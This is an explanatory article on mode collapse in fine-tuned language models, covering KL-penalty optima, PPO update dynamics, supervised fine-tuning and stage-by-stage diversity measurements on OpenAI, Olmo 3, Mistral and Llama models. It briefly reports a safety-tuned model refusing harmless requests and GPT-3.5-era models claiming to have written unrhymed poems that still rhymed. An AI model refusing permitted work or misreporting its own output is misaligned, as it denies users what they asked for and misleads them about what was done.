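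The author did give a reason why RLHF might narrow a model less than SFT. The KL penalty in RLHF also limits how far the model's entropy can move, and ordinary SFT has no such penalty. But the limit can be weak. Moving from an even choice among 101 integers to a 50% preference for one of them produces a KL divergence of about 1.62 nats. At a β of 0.001, the value janus gave for one Anthropic paper, the penalty would reduce the reward by less than 0.002, so even a slight preference in the reward model could outweigh it. The author did not claim that the bound was tight enough to matter, and mentioned in the comments that an Anthropic paper had suggested the penalty might be irrelevant.

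OpenAI also mixed a small fraction of GPT-3's original training text into reinforcement learning, and continued to apply log loss to that text, to keep InstructGPT near its starting point. The Conjecture author agreed that this probably affected the final model more than the earlier overfitting did.

The author also argued that the samples from RLHF models used for FeedME probably didn't narrow text-davinci-002's outputs, since text-davinci-003 showed no collapse on 97. But text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, so it can't have been the source of those samples, and an earlier RLHF model might have behaved differently.

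### Gwern's reply

The first reply under *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had experimented extensively with GPT-3. Gwern found text-davinci-003 strikingly narrow. After a few hours of using it to generate waka, a form of Japanese verse, Gwern had no usable poems because they all read like greeting cards. text-davinci-002 readily changed the topic or even the form. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 also kept rhyming when users asked for unrhymed poetry, while their output stated that they had followed the request. Gwern ranked davinci as the most varied of the models, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003.

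This ranking conflicts with the random-number results, where text-davinci-002 was the narrower of the two tuned models. The Conjecture author asked whether the two models collapse in different places. Gwern answered that text-davinci-002 also gives mediocre text by default, but instructions or examples steer it away from such text much more easily, so the problem is less noticeable.

Gwern's evidence consists of impressions, with no counts, and impressions can change. In the same discussion, Gwern praised GPT-4's poetry as easy to steer but withdrew this in a later edit, unsure whether OpenAI's updates had made the model worse or the first impression had been too generous. Gwern also hadn't used code-davinci-002 enough to judge its variety.

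More importantly, the reply argued that measured entropy at each token can stay high even when every text reaches the same outcome. Gwern compared this to a chess game between very unequal players, in which the stronger player may have many equally good moves at every turn, all leading to a win.

The sentiment model whose stories always ended in a wedding party makes the problem concrete. Imagine that it writes stories of 200 tokens and always has three equally likely choices for the next one. Its entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats per token, and it can write about 3²⁰⁰ different stories, all of which end in a wedding. For comparison, imagine a second model with just as much freedom of wording, whose stories are also divided equally among ten endings. The entropy of a whole text can be split into two parts:

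$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{ending}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{ending}).$$

The wording contributes about 220 nats of entropy for both models. The ending contributes nothing for the wedding model and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for the other. Over 200 tokens, the difference is about 0.012 nats per token, or roughly 1%. A reader would notice the repeated ending after a few stories, but the difference would be very hard to see on a graph of average token entropy.

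Gwern suggested measuring entropy over longer stretches of text, or comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to place texts with similar meanings close together. Longer stretches wouldn't be enough in this example, because the 220 nats from wording would still be far larger than the 2.30 nats from the ending. The measure has to reflect differences in content but not in wording. Embeddings are one attempt at this, but the Conjecture author had already tried OpenAI's and given up because they put similar completions far apart. For the wedding stories, someone could sort a hundred samples by how they end.

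The random-integer test avoids this difficulty because the whole answer is a single token. It measures variety well for that one choice but not across a longer text, so text-davinci-003's flatter distribution over integers is compatible with Gwern's complaint about its poems.

### The missing baseline

The first version of the Conjecture comparison used davinci as the base model. After a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from code-davinci-002, the author switched to that model. A comparison with davinci can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the extra next-token training that came before it. As janus had noted, the two base models differ little on random integers. Nobody in the discussion reported greentext results for code-davinci-002.

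On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced by email that it would end access to its Codex models, including code-davinci-002, in three days, which left little time to fill that gap. In the email, which is posted in the OpenAI user forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI described Codex as a free limited beta and told customers to move to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a chat model that can't replace a base model in this comparison.

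AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted about a hundred academic papers that had used Codex. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex for a limited period. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists davinci, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002 under a shutdown date of 4 January 2024. Since then, outside researchers have had no public way to rerun janus's or Conjecture's comparisons.

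The surviving results still support janus's basic observation, since text-davinci-002's outputs were narrower than its base model's on both of janus's number prompts. They don't support the original title, because OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. They don't rule out RLHF as a cause either, because an RLHF model may have written some of text-davinci-002's training samples. Adding text-davinci-003 to the comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, because that model went through both and OpenAI has not disclosed how its data differed from text-davinci-002's. To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers need to know what a model trained on and to test it before and after each stage. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later took this approach to study how each step of a typical pipeline changes diversity.

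## Why would preference training narrow a model's outputs?

Researchers who trained language models with reinforcement learning had noticed narrowing years before janus's post and explained it without simulator theory. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, May 2022) called it distribution collapse and cited reports going back to 2017, from video captioning, summarization, translation, dialogue and story generation. If training maximizes only the average reward of sampled responses, the best possible model gives all its probability to the response that scores highest.

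Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the base model gives equally often, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. That mix earns 0.8 on average, while always giving the first response earns 1.0. Even the good second response earns 0.1 less than the first each time the model uses it. Korbak and colleagues stressed that neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent this narrowing. They conceded that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one. But a spread of outputs also shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most likely output is often poor.

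### The optimum with a KL penalty

Write π₀ for the starting model, π for the model in training and r(y) for the reward of response y. With a KL penalty, training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the KL term is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses that π gives. To find the best π, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

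with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective gives an identity that also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the optimum. For the three responses above, it gives these probabilities:

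| β | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.5 | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39.8% | 36.0% | 24.2% | 1.08 nats |
| 0.1 | 72.8% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 0.61 nats |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1 in 72 billion | 0.04 nats |

The probability ratio between any two responses is their ratio in the starting model times exp(reward gap / β). Multiplying every reward by ten therefore has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value such as the 0.001 that janus quoted means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

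A KL penalty leaves every response some probability at the optimum, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that this prevents mode collapse. But a response can still be too unlikely to appear in practice, for example if its probability is 1 in 72 billion.

### Small majorities become near certainties

When developers fit a reward model to raters' comparisons, they usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), which is called the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of raters prefers A, the fitted reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this gap into the optimum, which gives

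$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B and β is 0.1, the optimum raises those odds to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues give the example of an 80% majority, which becomes 99.9999%. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the result applies to both.

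Even a slight preference among raters can narrow a model's outputs. Suppose that a model picks evenly among the integers from 0 to 100, and raters prefer 97 to each of the others 51.2% of the time. With a β of 0.01, the optimum gives 97 about half of the total probability. The argument that variety should survive among random numbers therefore holds only if raters' preferences are almost exactly even, in which case the formula keeps the starting model's ratios.

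Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and that much of this was probably noise, in which case favouring the majority corrects mistakes. But they also imagine a survey of opinion on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If the model starts with equal probability on each policy and β is 0.1, the optimal trained model gives the most popular one a probability of more than 99.99%.

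### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also favour text because it is familiar, a tendency that *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls typicality bias. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with showing that biases in preference data reduce diversity.

Its effect follows from the optimum. Familiar text is roughly text to which the base model gives a high probability. So write the reward as r(y) = q(y) + t ln π₀(y), where q is the response's quality apart from familiarity and t is the strength of the bias. Then

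$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + t/\beta}\, e^{q(y)/\beta}.$$

Any positive t raises the base probabilities to a power above 1. For example, three responses of equal quality might have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If t and β are both 0.1, the power is 2 and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. If t is 0.4, the power is 5 and they become 92%, 7% and 1%. A temperature of 0.2 would have the same effect as a power of 5 if it applied to whole responses instead of single tokens.

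Typicality bias can therefore narrow outputs even when raters see no difference in quality. But, like a lower temperature, it can't change how equally good responses rank in probability, so it also doesn't explain how 97 became more likely than 42.

### A collapsed target

The narrow distributions in these examples are exact solutions to the training problem. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, with commonly used settings, the objective specifies a collapsed target, so even an algorithm that worked perfectly would produce collapse.

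GX-Chen and colleagues trace this partly to the exponential, which turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability when β is low. They also point to responses with equal rewards, which are common in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where every correct answer may earn 1 and every wrong one 0. Suppose the base model solves a problem by one correct method 9% of the time and by another 0.1% of the time. The two methods keep their ratio of 90 to 1 at any value of β, so when training with a low β nearly eliminates the wrong answers, they end up at about 98.9% and 1.1%. Equal rewards therefore explain why a rare method stays rare, but not why a model would lose variety that its base model had.

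GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving rare good responses a larger reward. Two responses are equally likely at the optimum when they have the same value of r(y) + β ln π₀(y). With a β of 0.1, a response 90 times less likely under π₀ would need an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 90, or 0.45. They report that the larger rewards increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and models that generate molecules.

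Another possible remedy is to reverse the KL divergence. The usual penalty averages over the tuned model's responses, so the cost of dropping a response altogether is finite. The reversed penalty, called forward KL, averages over the starting model's responses and becomes infinite if the tuned model drops any of them. It sounds like a guarantee of variety, but GX-Chen and colleagues found that it also tends to specify a concentrated target. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for this penalty:

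$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, a β of 0.1 gives 71%, 23% and 6%, and a β of 0.02 gives 92%, 6% and 1%. As β falls, the losing responses shrink roughly in proportion to it instead of exponentially. So the choice of divergence does make a difference, as Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue for checkable tasks, but one response still takes over when β is small enough.

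### The update equation

The equation used to update a model during training may also contribute to mode collapse. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, 2023) examines this possibility for PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for text-davinci-003. Alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) made the theoretical argument. PPO changes a response's probability according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the reward the system currently expects.

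In Turner's example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The two words start out equally likely, and the expected reward starts at 0. After each completion, the expected reward becomes the reward just received. The first "wedding" exceeds the expected reward by 1, and adding this difference, called the advantage, to the word's logit raises its probability to 73%. If "party" comes next, its reward is 0.5 below the new expectation, so its logit falls by 0.5. Another "wedding" then exceeds the expectation by 0.5, so its logit rises by 0.5. Each later round widens the gap between the logits by 1, so the probability of "wedding" approaches 1, even though these rounds provide no new information about either word.

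Turner proposed subtracting the expected reward of the chosen word. Updates then stop once the system predicts both rewards correctly, with "wedding" at about 62%. In this example, the result matches the KL optimum at β = 1.

Turner and Einhorn tested the new rule on a tiny transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. With PPO, the model quickly learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. With the new rule, it didn't settle on a single strategy. But the results varied between runs and may have been drifting towards random choice, in which case the model may have avoided collapse largely because it failed to learn.

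A commenter blamed the crude estimate of the expected reward. A better estimate would stop the oscillation, but it wouldn't prevent collapse. If the model writes "wedding" with probability p, the correct expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5p. "Wedding" then has an advantage of 0.5(1 − p), which stays positive until p reaches 1. The collapse comes from maximizing average reward, as Korbak and colleagues had already explained. Turner later wrote that he had come to think RLHF was less responsible for collapse in language models, although he stood by the analysis under its assumptions.

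The steps of training can matter more when several responses are equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses a simple case in which each response has its own logit. Each logit rises at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. If two responses have the same positive advantage, the more common one therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other.

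Suppose that two correct answers start at 50% and 30%, and a wrong one at 20%. Solving the equations puts the correct answers at 78% and 21% when the wrong one has fallen to 1%, and at 90% and 10% when it has fallen to 0.1%. The optimum with a KL penalty would have kept the correct answers at their original ratio of 5 to 3. The theorem behind Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable covers only the objective without a penalty.

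One proposed fix divides each reward by how often the response currently appears, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, the standard algorithm concentrated on one region, while the modified one covered all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid with sixteen such regions, the reduction was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

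### Narrow examples without a reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can narrow a model's outputs without any reward, because the model learns the distribution of its examples. Suppose a base model picks evenly among ten numbers, and developers fine-tune it on examples in which the answer is 7 eight times out of ten. The loss is lowest when the model answers "7" 80% of the time, which matches the new data. Style could narrow in a similar way if a few writers following the same guidelines wrote all the examples.

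SFT preserves only the variety in its training examples, even though it minimizes a forward KL divergence, which has a reputation for preserving variety. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a model whose probability has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. In its example, SFT shifts probability away from the old peak to cover the new examples, whereas reinforcement learning can move the new peak into place without changing the old one.

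One round of fine-tuning on highly rated samples, as in FeedME, multiplies each response's probability by its chance of a top rating. This is the KL optimum with a β of 1 if the reward is the logarithm of that chance. Repeating the process n times, each time sampling from the latest model, has the same effect as a β of 1/n. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, likewise thought that FeedME was probably much the same as a reinforcement learning update. So selection by raters could still have narrowed text-davinci-002's outputs, even though OpenAI turned out not to have used RLHF on it.

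### Changing the objective

If the objective causes the narrowing, then changing it should bring variety back. Slocum and colleagues tested this by splitting the KL penalty into its two parts. One part rewards the model for high entropy, and the other rewards it for giving responses that the starting model finds likely. Both normally have the weight β. In their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the entropy has its own weight, α, and the optimum becomes

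$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

This is the usual optimum with a temperature of α/β applied to whole responses. Unlike ordinary temperature, this never makes a worse-ranked response more likely than a better-ranked one.

The experiment used versions of Mistral-7B, an open language model, trained with DPO and with SPL at a β of 0.1. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The table gives the share of problems each model solved at least once. On GSM8K, "hard" problems were those that another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve.

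| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

SPL also produced 17% more distinct solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH. The restored variety helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts, but not on medium problems or with a single attempt. The better setting of α differed between the two benchmarks. With min-p sampling added, which discards tokens far less likely than the top one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard MATH problems.

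The experiment supports the general claim that the objective controls variety, but it provides little evidence for majority amplification, because a bonus for entropy should increase variety whatever had reduced it. Under Slocum and colleagues' formula, raising α from 0.10 to 0.11 also lowers a 60% majority's share of the outputs only from 98.3% to 97.6%. The change has a much larger effect on long solutions, whose probabilities can differ enormously. If one solution is e⁵⁰ times as likely as another under DPO, it is about e⁴⁵ times as likely under SPL, which reduces the ratio between them by a factor of roughly 94.

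*Forty Shades of Blue* describes a more direct approach, which rewards responses for differing from others to the same prompt, as long as they pass a quality threshold. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades before this training and 40 after it. The trained model's prompts assigned it several numbered roles, such as "You are role 3", so its variety partly depends on changes to the prompt.

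### Is a collapsed model still a Bayesian update?

Korbak and colleagues interpreted the KL optimum as a Bayesian posterior, which the tuned model approximates. The starting model is the prior, and e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response. In their view, this explains how RLHF preserves the starting model's fluency and diversity. They concluded that reinforcement learning was the wrong framework for fine-tuning, because maximizing reward without the KL penalty ruins a model, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They acknowledged that their account didn't yet explain some experimental results, such as Anthropic's finding that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

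Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know whether this Bayesian picture describes real models, because they hoped researchers could use language models safely as predictors, and a model that had undergone a Bayesian update would still be a predictor. They took mode collapse as a sign that real models do not fully fit the picture. A model tuned by reinforcement learning finds one way to earn a high reward and keeps using it, neglecting others that may be equally good. One of their examples is a model trained to avoid harm that refuses harmless requests. They thought such models might also differ from predictors in more worrying ways.

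One explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to something people write, but only lightly for writing things that nobody would. If human approval stands in for what people would write, RLHF instead penalizes a model for writing what people wouldn't, and does little to make it cover everything they would.

For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that mode collapse might be desirable. A researcher who wants to predict what people will write doesn't want a model that often produces text no person would. Greenblatt's example of the stray token illustrates the problem.

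GX-Chen and colleagues' result makes mode collapse weaker evidence that a model has departed from the Bayesian update. When β is small, the Bayesian posterior is itself narrow, so a model that almost always gives one answer may still match it. Hubinger and colleagues also doubted that Korbak and colleagues' proof applies when developers stop training early, although they thought experiments suggested that early stopping has much the same practical effect as an explicit penalty.

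Responses with equal rewards allow a clearer test, because at the optimum they keep their original ratio at every β. If training makes a model strongly favour one of them, the model no longer matches the Bayesian account, perhaps because of the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe. To check this for the integers from 0 to 100, a researcher would need each number's probability before and after training and its score from the reward model. The comparisons of OpenAI's 2022 models included probabilities but no reward scores, so they can't show whether training reached a narrow optimum or failed to reach a wider one.

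## How much variety do post-trained models lose?

OpenAI has withdrawn its 2022 models, so later measurements rely largely on open models whose developers publish both the base and tuned versions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that two fully post-trained versions of one such model kept only 34% and 38% of the base model's variety in meaning. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, and much of the loss happened before any preference training.

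### Ways to measure variety

Variety within a prompt is how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ, and variety across prompts is how much its responses to different prompts differ. A model that gives one fixed, correct answer to each question has no variety within a prompt but plenty across prompts. Christiano's wedding-party model had little variety across prompts, however much its wording changed.

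Lexical measures count the distinct words and short word sequences in a set of responses, usually with a correction for length. Semantic measures turn each response into an embedding and calculate the average distance between pairs. This average is close to 0 when the responses mean nearly the same thing. Logical measures use a classifier to predict whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On the scale that Karouzos and colleagues use, 0 means the responses all imply each other, and a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications.

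The Vendi score converts semantic variety into an effective number of different responses. For K responses, the calculation starts with a matrix of the similarity between every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and divides every entry by K. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K of this matrix add up to one, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

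For 16 responses, this gives:

| Set of 16 responses | Vendi score |
| --- | --- |
| All identical | 1 |
| 15 identical, one unrelated | 1.26 |
| Two unrelated groups of eight identical responses | 2 |
| Every pair slightly different (similarity 0.88) | 1.93 |
| All unrelated | 16 |

A score near 2 can therefore mean two entirely different answers or sixteen slight variations on one.

### Before and after RLHF

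Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, knowing what each had been trained on. Nobody could make this comparison with OpenAI's models. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries (SFT) and fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons. They then trained the SFT model against that reward model with PPO, at a β of 0.05. To measure variety among outputs for the same prompt, they sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs at a temperature of 1.

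Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF substantially reduced variety among responses to the same prompt compared with SFT. Variety among responses to different prompts also fell on some measures, but by less. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar kinds of input better than the SFT models, so the researchers described the result as a trade-off between generalization and diversity. They compared RLHF with SFT, so their results don't measure how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

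The evidence is weaker for instruction following, the study's other task. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarizes the study as finding no meaningful difference in diversity on that task. One possible reason is that the SFT model for this task was trained on responses written by text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model. If those responses already lacked variety, further RLHF had less variety to remove.

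The way variety is measured also affects which training stage appears responsible for the loss. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. This fits Gwern's point that a model can have many choices at every token and still reach the same ending.

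### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for Olmo 3, its family of open models, along with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from after each stage of post-training. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, programming and story writing. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, using about 500 prompts for most tasks. When a model wrote out its reasoning first, they compared only the final answers.

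Apart from the base model, the checkpoints belong to three lineages. The Think models reason in writing before they answer. They learned this from about 2.3 million examples produced by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including several GPT models. Both lineages then went through DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks. For the third lineage, RL-Zero, the developers applied RL directly to the base model.

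The table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. Lexical diversity mostly held steady or rose, so the tuned models expressed much the same content in varied wording. A study that counted only distinct words could have missed the loss.

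In the Think lineage, nearly all of the loss came at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the narrow training data, since the two related teacher models behind it probably give similar answers. Instruct-SFT's developers started from Think-SFT, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity left, rather than from the base model itself. The second round of SFT used broader data and raised that figure to 62%, restoring about two-fifths of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues describe Think-SFT as losing more than Instruct-SFT on all 15 tasks, but in their own results Instruct-SFT lost more on two of them, IFEval and WildBench.

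DPO then removed 23 of the Instruct model's remaining 62 points of diversity, more than a third. In the Think lineage it removed about a tenth. The preference data differed somewhat between the two lineages, but Karouzos and colleagues think the starting point mattered more, because Think had already lost most of its diversity before DPO. DPO doesn't always reduce diversity. On GSM8K it increased Instruct's by 21 points, and RL then removed 37.

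The 93% that RL-Zero kept is weak evidence that RL preserves variety when it improves a model a great deal. The training had no KL penalty to limit the narrowing, but it seems to have changed most of these models only modestly. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models answered between 50% and 61% of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One of the code models, which the developers trained for longer, is more informative because it improved a great deal. It solved 66.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, far more than the base model did. Its diversity over all responses was slightly higher than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but its diversity among correct programs was lower (0.071 against 0.123).

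### What this means for blaming RLHF

Gwern's page *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of preference-learning methods such as RLHF. The Olmo 3 results partly support this, since DPO caused a large loss in the Instruct lineage. But preference training can't directly explain the 62% that Think lost before DPO began.

It could still be an indirect cause. The teacher models had themselves been post-trained, and Think may have inherited their narrowness, as text-davinci-002 may have from the models that wrote its samples. To find out where the narrowing began, researchers would need to measure variety in both the teachers and the teachers' base models.

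None of the 13 checkpoints went through RLHF in the strict sense, so the Olmo 3 results can't show how much variety RLHF would have removed. Kirk and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that RLHF reduced variety in their experiments. Together, the two studies suggest that several kinds of post-training can reduce variety, and that which stage reduces it most depends on the data and on how much variety remains when the stage begins.

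The role of data is also uncertain. The Think and Instruct examples differed in their number of teachers, their subjects and whether they included reasoning, and nobody varied the number of teachers on its own. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that data affects how quickly a model loses variety but not how much it finally keeps, since both lineages ended at nearly the same level. This is weak evidence, because there are only two lineages and they share a base model, their first round of SFT and an RL method.

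Another possibility is that written reasoning itself makes the Think models' answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave these models an empty reasoning block so that they would answer immediately. They report that this restored no diversity on any task and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summarization. On Reddit posts, the final Think model's semantic diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose for both sets of news articles. However, the model's win rate against reference summaries of the Reddit posts fell from 38% to 12.5%, so some of the restored variety may consist of bad summaries.

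### How much of the loss is wrong answers?

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, which few users would mind. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic diversity among all 16 responses and again among only the correct ones, using six tasks where a program can check whether a response is right. If tuning had removed only errors, diversity among the correct responses would stay the same. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model, and the last column divides the fall in diversity among correct responses by the fall among all responses.

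| Task | All responses | Correct responses only | Share of the fall that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
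| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower shares for IFEval (83%) and mathematics (57% to 64%), perhaps because they averaged over more models. Their figures for MBPP leave about 62% of the fall in variety among the correct programs, so the 38% they describe as genuine narrowing looks like the share due to errors.

So on five of the six tasks, most of the loss was a real narrowing of correct answers. HumanEval looks different, but the comparison there is less reliable. The base model solved fewer than a fifth of the HumanEval problems per attempt, and a problem counts only if a model solved it at least twice. The base model's figure therefore comes from a few problems, which were probably the easiest and left the least room for different solutions. A base model that could solve the wider range of problems the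 Instruct model solved might have shown more variety, so 10% may be too low.

The loss of variety also reduces how much a user gains from asking the same question several times. On GSM8K, the base model was right 56% of the time with one attempt and 80% of the time when its most common answer out of 16 was used. The Think model scored 93% either way, because its answers agreed so closely that voting added almost nothing. A single answer from the Think model was still more reliable than the base model's vote, so the lost variety mattered little for someone who wants the answer to a school mathematics problem.

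### Better stories that resemble each other

The trade is harder to judge for story writing because it has no answer key. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had an average Vendi score of 6.9, the highest of any task, while the final Think and Instruct models both scored 2.6. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

That judge saw only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalize a model for writing much the same story in all 16 samples. janus had described the same weakness in the training of image generators. The tuned model is probably the better choice for a reader who wants one good story, but an editor choosing among 16 drafts loses more from the tuning. Still, the logical measure stayed above 1 for both tuned models, which suggests that their stories differed in what happened.

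Part of the base model's advantage may also be an artefact of repetition. Its stories were measured as more varied, yet their lexical diversity was only 0.23, compared with 0.80 for the Think model, which suggests that many of them got stuck repeating phrases. When Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model with its recommended settings, including a temperature of 1, the figure rose to 0.36, which is consistent with less repetition. Sixteen stories that repeat different phrases would have very different embeddings and so count as varied, but that variety would be of little use to most writers.

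Across all 15 tasks, the base model's semantic diversity was about 11% lower at the study's settings than at the recommended ones. These settings, if anything, made the base model look less varied than it normally is, so the lower temperature does not explain the overall loss.

### Attractors in an open model

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, ran an experiment similar to janus's attractor experiment on a model whose base version is public. He compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with its chat version by having each complete the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, at a temperature of 1 and with up to 128 tokens per completion. The chat model's completions fell into distinct clusters of similar text, while the base model's were more scattered.

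Mohammadi then edited the chat model's text partway through to steer it away from its usual responses. The model returned to one of them, while the base model was more flexible. This makes it less likely that attractors were peculiar to text-davinci-002, but the prompt asks for facts about a real person, and any well-informed writer would return to the same few facts. Editing an invented story would be a harder test.

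Mohammadi also had each model write 100 customer profiles with product reviews, and the chat model's were more repetitive. In another test, each model wrote 100 continuations of a story about the head of a startup, and the chat model's next-token entropy was lower. He attributes the differences to RLHF, but the chat model had also gone through SFT, which may have caused some of them.

### Tasks that need unpredictable answers

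Narrow answers to a factual question may just be correct. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) chose tasks where predictability is a fault, such as picking random numbers. Tuned models favoured 7, which is the same kind of failure janus found with 97 in earlier models.

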